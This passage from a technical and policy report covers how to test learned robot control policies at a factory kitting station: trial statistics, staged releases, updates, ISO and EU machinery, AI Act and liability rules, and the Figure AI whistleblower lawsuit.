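A tester can measure the gap between simulated and real forces by running the same 100 disturbances in simulation and on the real station. If the real peak forces are up to 2.5 times the simulated ones, a simulated peak of 10 N could mean 25 N in reality, which is over the station's 20 N limit. The tester has to compare each type of contact separately, because a simulation that is accurate for placing a washer may not be accurate for wedging it. Simulation is still an efficient way to find dangerous situations, which the tester can then reproduce on the real robot.

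### How many trials are enough

Suppose a station completes $n$ trials without a failure. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

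This is the limit that the tester used when counting wedges, and statisticians call it the rule of three. For a station that fills 1,000 trays a day, it gives:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 5 every 3 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 every 2.7 years |

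GEN-1's hour of kitting without help is therefore weak evidence about rare failures. A single station would have to run for over eight years without a failure to show a failure rate of one in a million. One failure in 1,800 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.17% to about 0.26%.

The rule can easily give too favourable a result. If the tester runs 100 trials in a row with the same parts and lighting, the outcomes will resemble one another. Let $m$ be the number of trials per session and $\rho$ the correlation between outcomes within a session. The trials are then worth roughly

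$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 18 sessions of 100 trials and a correlation of 0.1, 1,800 trials are worth only 165, and the upper limit rises to 1.8%.

Repeating the test until the policy passes can also give a misleading result. A policy that fails 0.17% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 1,800 trials without a failure. If the supplier makes ten ineffective fixes and repeats the full test after each one, the chance that at least one test shows no failures is 40%. The supplier should therefore report every attempt.

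Testing mishaps directly saves a great deal of time. If serious failures happen only during the kitting station's 20 daily mishaps, 3,000 trials with deliberate disturbances and no serious failure give an upper limit on the serious failure rate of 0.1% per mishap, or one in 50,000 trays. Establishing the same limit with ordinary trays would take 150,000 trials. The saving depends on choosing disturbances that resemble the real mishaps.

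Even a one-in-a-million chance of a crushed finger is too high, because a company with 500 such stations would have an injury every two days. Evidence about severe harm therefore has to come mainly from testing the speed caps, force limits and stops under the worst commands a policy could send.

### Robots that share weights

Those 500 stations would probably run the same policy, so their failures would not be independent. Suppose each station has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, about one station in the group fails every two days. If a shared cause triggers them all, all 500 stations fail together on about one day in 1,000. The average number of faults per day is the same, but only the second case would overwhelm the technicians and remote operators.

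A shared cause could be as ordinary as a supplier giving its brackets a shinier finish, which could make the policy locate their edges incorrectly. The robots' movements would differ somewhat, because each starts from different random noise, but they would all be prone to the same error.

Running 1,800 trials on 100 robots instead of one covers more lighting conditions, worn grippers and batches of parts. But all 100 robots run the same policy, so a situation that none of them encountered in the trials remains untested for the whole fleet.

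Sharing weights also has an advantage, because a failure at one station reveals a risk at all the others. If a robot cracks a trim piece while regrasping it, the company can suspend that recovery move at every station the same day. This requires a central log and a way to narrow the robots' permissions remotely. Each robot must also be able to hold its safe state for a long time, because staff can't visit 500 stations in an hour.

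### What an update does to earlier evidence

An update can make a robot more dangerous even if its training data contain nothing dangerous. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three policies on demonstrations without hazards, using the same kinds of objects and instructions as in their tests. All three then caused harm more often in the hazardous scenes:

| Policy | Harm before fine-tuning | Harm after fine-tuning |
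|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% |

The policies had been safer mainly because they were too clumsy to complete the tasks. Lyu and colleagues instead found that, across different models, the more capable ones were usually safer. The tasks probably explain the difference. A skilled robot can complete Lyu and colleagues' tasks while avoiding the hazard, but the hazardous tasks in *Look Before You Jump In* cannot be completed safely. An update that makes the kitting robot more dexterous could therefore reduce collisions but increase forbidden recoveries.

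Once the weights change, the old version's clean record no longer puts an upper bound on the new version's failure rate. Showing that nothing has got worse also takes many trials. If the old version makes a certain error in 1% of mishaps, the tester needs about 1,800 trials of each version for an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 2%. Replaying every past failure takes much less time and should come first, but it can detect only the return of known faults.

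Some test results remain valid after an update. If the engineer measured the stopping distance by running a worst-case program in place of the policy, new weights do not change the result, but a heavier gripper or a higher speed limit does. The new policy may trigger the stop more or less often, so the tester still has to count interventions.

Changing the prompt, moving a camera or adding a demonstration to the model's memory can alter the robot's behaviour as much as new weights can. The test record should therefore identify the whole configuration, and any change to that configuration should trigger a rerun of at least the tests whose results it could affect.

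### A staged release

The operator can introduce a new version in stages, exposing people to it only after it has passed the earlier tests. The thresholds below are for the kitting station and would differ elsewhere.

| Stage | What happens | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | 30,000 disturbed runs, some with injected faults | No run contains a severe violation | A severe violation occurs: return to training or redesign |
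| 2. Instrumented dummies | Force- and pressure-sensing hands and arms lie in the bins and in the robot's path | All readings are within the limits, even under worst-case commands | A reading exceeds a limit: correct the hardware or settings and repeat |
| 3. Fenced trials | 3,000 disturbed trials with real parts and nobody inside the fence | No trial contains a serious violation | A new forbidden behaviour appears: return to simulation |
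| 4. Supervised use | One station runs for 60 days with a worker nearby and an observer holding a stop button | No serious event occurs and interventions do not increase | A limit is exceeded or somebody has to stop the robot at the last moment: return to fenced trials |
| 5. Wider use | The version goes to 5% of stations, then 25%, then all, with at least two weeks between steps | Each group does as well as the supervised station | The same fault appears at two stations: return both to supervised use and pause the rollout |

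Tests with dummies can measure how hard the robot hits a hand, but dummies do not flinch, lean in or snatch a part back. Supervised use is the first stage that includes such behaviour. At 20 mishaps a day, 60 days give about 1,200 mishaps, so a record with no serious failures would support an upper limit of 0.25% per mishap on the serious failure rate. This evidence is weaker than that from the fenced trials, but it comes from real mishaps around a person.

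The operator also has to check the supplier's terms before people enter the station. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for its supervising model, Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. A station that uses such a model should therefore pass the dummy tests with the model switched off. The operator also shouldn't rely on the model alone to judge the test runs, since ER 2 often misjudged a task's progress in the tests that Hansen and Xu report.

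The operator can classify serious events with the severity scale in *From bits to atoms* (2026). Level S4 covers a breach of the safety limits, an imminent risk that requires a protective intervention, and less severe injury or damage. Level S5 covers death and severe injury, even if no safety mechanism failed. At the kitting station, an S4 event would send the version back to fenced trials, and an S5 event would halt every robot that runs it. A routine slowdown when a worker approaches should not count as S4, or the station would never get out of fenced trials.

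An update does not always have to repeat every test stage. Testing restarts in simulation if the station gets new weights or a new demonstration in memory, and with the dummies if it gets a new gripper or a higher speed limit. If an update causes trouble in use, the quickest remedy is to restore the previous version, so the operator should keep that version ready on every robot, with the prompt, memory and settings it had when it passed its tests.

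## Standards, law and who answers for harm

By the end of a staged release, the kitting station's supplier has a large file of test results. Standards and laws determine who may demand that file and who pays if a worker still gets hurt. Several of them are changing. In the European Union, new liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and new machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027.

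### Which standard covers which robot

Part 1 of the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218 treats the robot as an incomplete machine and excludes service robots and consumer products, according to ISO (2025). Part 2 covers the whole installation. A certificate for the arm is therefore weak evidence that a kitting station is safe, because the gripper, the trays and the policy create most of the risk there.

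The previous edition required Performance Level d, the level that Digit's safety controller meets, for safety functions in general. IBF Solutions explains that Part 2 now sets a default level for each function. A protective stop, which a scanner might trigger, needs level d, as does the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. An emergency stop needs only level c, presumably because it backs up other safeguards. A designer may depart from these defaults after a more thorough risk assessment.

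The European Commission listed both parts of the standard under the old Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so a robot that complies is now presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But the directive expires on 20 January 2027, so a supplier whose robot reaches the market later should check that the Commission has also listed the standard under the new Machinery Regulation.

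Robots that serve the public, patients or households come under ISO 13482 instead. Perlo, Robev and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe a 2025 edition that emphasises reliable sensors and using several kinds of sensor to verify a decision. They also find that even recent updates to robot standards do not address highly autonomous robots capable of advanced reasoning.

No finished ISO standard covers the hazard of a walking robot, such as a humanoid, falling over in a factory. BSI, the British standards body, points out that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap, but in June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, with the enquiry and approval stages still to come. A second part, on integrating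 such robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

Functional-safety standards work well for a function with a short specification, such as "stop if anyone crosses this line". Every input has one correct response, and engineers can estimate how often the hardware will fail to produce it. Suppose a stop has two independent channels, either of which can halt the robot. If each fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda$, and a test every $T$ hours reveals any failed channel, the rate at which both are out of action is roughly

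$$\lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda$$

where $\beta$ is the share of failures that disable both channels at once. With one failure per 100,000 hours in each channel, a test every 1,000 hours and $\beta = 2\%$, the result is 0.3 dangerous failures per million hours. Level d allows up to one.

A policy has no such specification, because nobody can list the correct response to every way a washer might fall. Duplicating the policy doesn't help much either, because two copies with the same weights tend to make the same mistake in the same scene, so $\beta$ is close to 1. At the same failure rate per copy, the pair would fail ten times per million hours.

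Testing alone would take too long. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. With 500 stations running 16 hours a day, that would take 375 days, during which the developer could not update the system.

The usual approach is to certify a separate safety controller and give the policy no safety function. The certificate covers the stop function and the physical limits, but not mistakes made within those limits, such as returning rejected washers to stock. The protection is also only as reliable as the controller's sensors. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a safety layer that shares the policy's camera. If a pallet blocks the view, both receive the same wrong information about the scene, and the safety check confirms the policy's error.

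### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving behaviour

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep machine learning separate from safety functions. Its strictest category includes machines in which machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. An outside body must assess these machines before sale, according to a summary by the European Parliament. A kitting robot with a conventional safety controller would avoid that requirement, but it would probably apply to a humanoid that relies on a neural network to detect people and stop for them.

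The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a page from the testing industry, argues that the term covers any trained model, even one whose weights no longer change. On a narrower reading, it covers only machines that go on learning in use. That would exclude a policy with frozen weights but probably include GEN-1.5, because it learns from demonstrations in its memory. Manufacturers would be wise to assume the broad reading, since the extra duties are mostly ones that an improvising robot needs anyway:

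- The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

The first duty makes the station's permission table a legal document. If the manufacturer defines the task as "fill trays with four parts", a regrasp inside the robot's own area is arguably part of the task, but sorting leftover parts is not. The definition should therefore include the permitted recoveries. CEMA, the European association of farm-machinery makers, notes that the risk assessment also has to consider how the robot will behave after it is sold. A catalogue of improvised behaviour is good evidence for this part of the assessment.

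Other provisions of the Regulation apply to all machines. Neither the machine nor an operator may change safety settings in a hazardous way, including during a learning phase, so a shift leader's demonstration must not be able to raise a force limit. The Regulation also requires particular attention to preventing a held part from falling. The kitting station's manufacturer would therefore have to justify opening the gripper when the robot stops near a bin, by showing in the risk assessment that the short drop is less dangerous than a trapped hand.

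These duties fall on the manufacturer, which for a kitting station is normally the integrator who combines the arm, gripper and policy and sells the result. An operator who builds a station for its own use also counts as the manufacturer. An operator who changes a finished machine in a way its maker did not foresee can count as one too, if the change creates a new hazard or raises an existing risk, and also requires certain new protective measures. Fine-tuning that requires no such measures would not qualify, even if it gave the robot a dozen new ways to recover from errors.

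### The revised AI Act

Until this summer, AI in machinery fell under two overlapping sets of EU rules, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed most of the overlap by taking machinery out of the AI Act's main regime for high-risk systems. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, stay under the AI Act and have until 2 December 2027 to comply.

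*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new wording, under which the future requirements must reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

These requirements may not apply to the component that improvises. They cover AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, which for products generally means that the AI has a safety role and the product must be assessed by an outside body. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used only for automation or convenience. A policy that moves a heavy arm could easily meet that test. But if a conventional controller performs every safety function, the machine may not need an outside assessment, and the policy would then not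 be classified as high-risk. Separating the policy from the safety functions is good engineering, but on this reading it would also exempt the policy from the rules on monitoring and incident reports. The Commission should address this when it drafts the requirements.

### Product liability from 9 December

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It treats software as a product and, according to DataGuidance, an AI developer as a manufacturer. An injured worker can therefore bring a claim against a company that supplies only the robot's control policy, even though such a company has few direct duties under the Machinery Regulation. According to Reed Smith, companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

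Under the directive, claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can sometimes presume the defect or the link. Covington (2025) lists the main presumptions. A court may presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use. It may also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects that arise while they control the product, for instance through updates.

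Many countries keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product reached the market. Germany's draft law includes it, while Finland's does not. Developers have publicly reported that their models invent new grips and contacts, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that the general risk of improvised movements was undiscoverable, even if nobody had seen the particular movement before.

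Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that older products stay under the previous liability rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. A major update to a robot's control policy could therefore change which rules apply to it, even years after installation.

| Party | What it must show | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy developer | That its software was not defective, if a court presumes it was | The court | Products on the market after 9 December 2026 |
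| Integrator | Risk assessment, defined task, safety tests and logs | National authority on request; an outside body before sale if machine learning performs a safety function | 20 January 2027 |
| Integrator of high-risk AI | The additional AI requirements | The same bodies | By 2 August 2028 |
| Operator | That it protects its workers and follows the instructions for use | Labour inspectorate or accident insurer | Already in force under national law |

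### A broken finger at the kitting station

Suppose the station enters service in Germany in March 2027. The robot drops a bracket and picks it up again, but the bracket now sits one centimetre higher in the gripper. The safety controller calculates the bracket's depth from the gripper's position. When it calculates that 3 mm remain, it raises the force limit from 20 to 200 N. The real gap is 13 mm, and the bracket breaks the finger of a worker who has a fingertip in the gap while straightening the tray.

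The higher limit should have stayed locked until the robot had measured its new grip, but the integrator left out that check. The integrator is therefore the first party to claim against. It made the complete machine, and its risk assessment should have covered regrasping, which the catalogue had listed as a wanted behaviour.

The policy developer has a better defence, because the regrasp itself was ordinary and the integrator knew that grips would vary. That defence could weaken if the developer had, without telling anyone, sent an update that made unusual grips more common. The arm's maker is probably not liable, since the arm moved as commanded and its stop worked.

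In Germany, statutory accident insurance pays first for the worker's treatment and compensation, and it generally shields the employer from the worker's claim. The insurer can then seek to recover its costs from the integrator, or from the employer if the employer was grossly negligent. The integrator may try to recover part of the cost from the developer of the robot's policy. The directive limits such claims against very small software suppliers if the contract waives them. Covington reports that Germany's draft omits this rule because German contract law already allows such waivers.

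Much depends on what the logs contain:

| What the logs show | Who probably bears most of the cost |
|---|---|
| The controller raised the limit after a regrasp without measuring the grip | Integrator |
| An unannounced update had changed how the policy regrasps | Policy developer and integrator |
| A supervisor had bypassed the grip check to save time | Operator, unless the bypass was foreseeable and easy |
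| The grip sensor had failed and the controller did not detect it | Integrator and sensor maker |

Stanford Law School recommends recording the sensor readings, the model and controller versions, the proposed action, the safety layer's decision, the command to the motors and any intervention. Without a record of the proposed action, nobody can tell whether the policy proposed a bad movement or the controller altered a good one. The Machinery Regulation's one-year minimum for keeping data is too short, because an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The Regulation also reserves those data for national authorities checking compliance. Before installation, the companies should agree to preserve the complete record after any injury, and agree on who sends notice of updates and who may suspend the robot.

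### The United States and China

US law does not generally require companies to get government approval before selling an industrial robot. Employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, can penalise those that do not. Industry standards describe good practice. According to ANSI, the national standards body, a 2026 addition to the series on industrial mobile robots sets out what users must do to operate them safely.

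In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Workers' compensation usually prevents an injured employee from suing the employer, so the employee sues the robot's maker or integrator instead. An American version of the finger case would involve much the same parties, but the worker could not rely on the European presumptions.

China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm from defective products and requires them to act on defects they discover after sale, with warnings or recalls if necessary. As in much of Europe, producers have a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Perlo and colleagues expected China to introduce some of the world's most comprehensive rules for embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world). They cite its rules on remote software updates for autonomous vehicles, which address the concern that an update can hide a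 defect. The same concern applies to robots whose control policies can change overnight.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Outsiders may learn little about a robot before it injures someone, as an American lawsuit illustrates. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that the company dismissed several of his safety concerns and fired him days after he raised others with executives.

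Gizmodo quotes the engineer's claim that in his first week he found "no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting systems" or risk assessments. He also alleges that tests produced forces twenty times the pain threshold, Aigazine reports. The complaint, quoted by Newsio, describes a robot that had carved a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he told the chief executive and chief engineer that the robots could fracture a human skull.

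Figure denies the allegations. It said it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his claims in court. The reports of the filing include no ruling, so his allegations remain unproven.

The force figure is hard to interpret without knowing the body part, the contact area and the test conditions. If it is relative to the 140 N limit for a trapped hand, it means 2,800 N. A buyer or an inspector would need measurements like these, but these became public only through an employment dispute.

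### Mandatory testing and incident reporting

Perlo and colleagues propose that governments require safety evaluations and certification before robots of this kind enter public use, with stricter tests for riskier uses. Each system would come with a document describing its training, safety results and intended settings. They also want "black boxes" that record sensor input and, if possible, the robot's reasoning in the minutes before an accident.

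They concede that market pressure might make robots safer without new rules, but they expect competition to push the other way. They also doubt that existing consumer-safety laboratories could evaluate such systems, so a mandate could create a backlog before it improved safety. Small integrators would suffer most. Suppose 3,000 disturbed trials take two people 100 hours each at €60 an hour, for a total of €12,000. That is €24 per station for a fleet of 500, but a company building one custom station pays the full amount, and pays it again after every major update.

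A mandate should therefore begin with worst-case tests of contact force and stopping. An outside laboratory could run these tests and would not have to repeat them after every update to the robot's control policy. Tests of the control policy's own behaviour should be compulsory where people cannot easily keep their distance, as in homes and hospitals. For a factory station with a proven safety controller, the manufacturer could run the behaviour tests itself and keep the results for inspection.

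The case for compulsory incident reporting is stronger, because no single operator sees enough incidents to recognise a pattern. Suppose a fault occurs at each station once in ten years. An operator with ten stations sees it about once a year and may put it down to bad luck. Across 500 stations it occurs almost weekly, so a shared register would reveal the pattern within a month or two.

Deciding what to report is difficult. The OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* shows that a definition can be loose, since an automated label classed the Figure lawsuit as an "incident" while noting that no harm had yet occurred. The American rule is much narrower. Employers must promptly tell OSHA about deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes, so most broken fingers would go unreported. Reporting every mishap would be useless too, because 500 kitting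 stations with 20 mishaps each per day would file 10,000 reports daily.

A workable rule would require a report when a robot injures someone, exceeds a force or speed limit near a person, or fails to stop on command. Each report should include the version of the robot's control policy and whether the robot was recovering from a mishap. Companies will worry about lawsuits and trade secrets, and recordings from a home or hospital are sensitive, so a public register could list only the type of event and the versions involved, while the investigating authority keeps the recordings.
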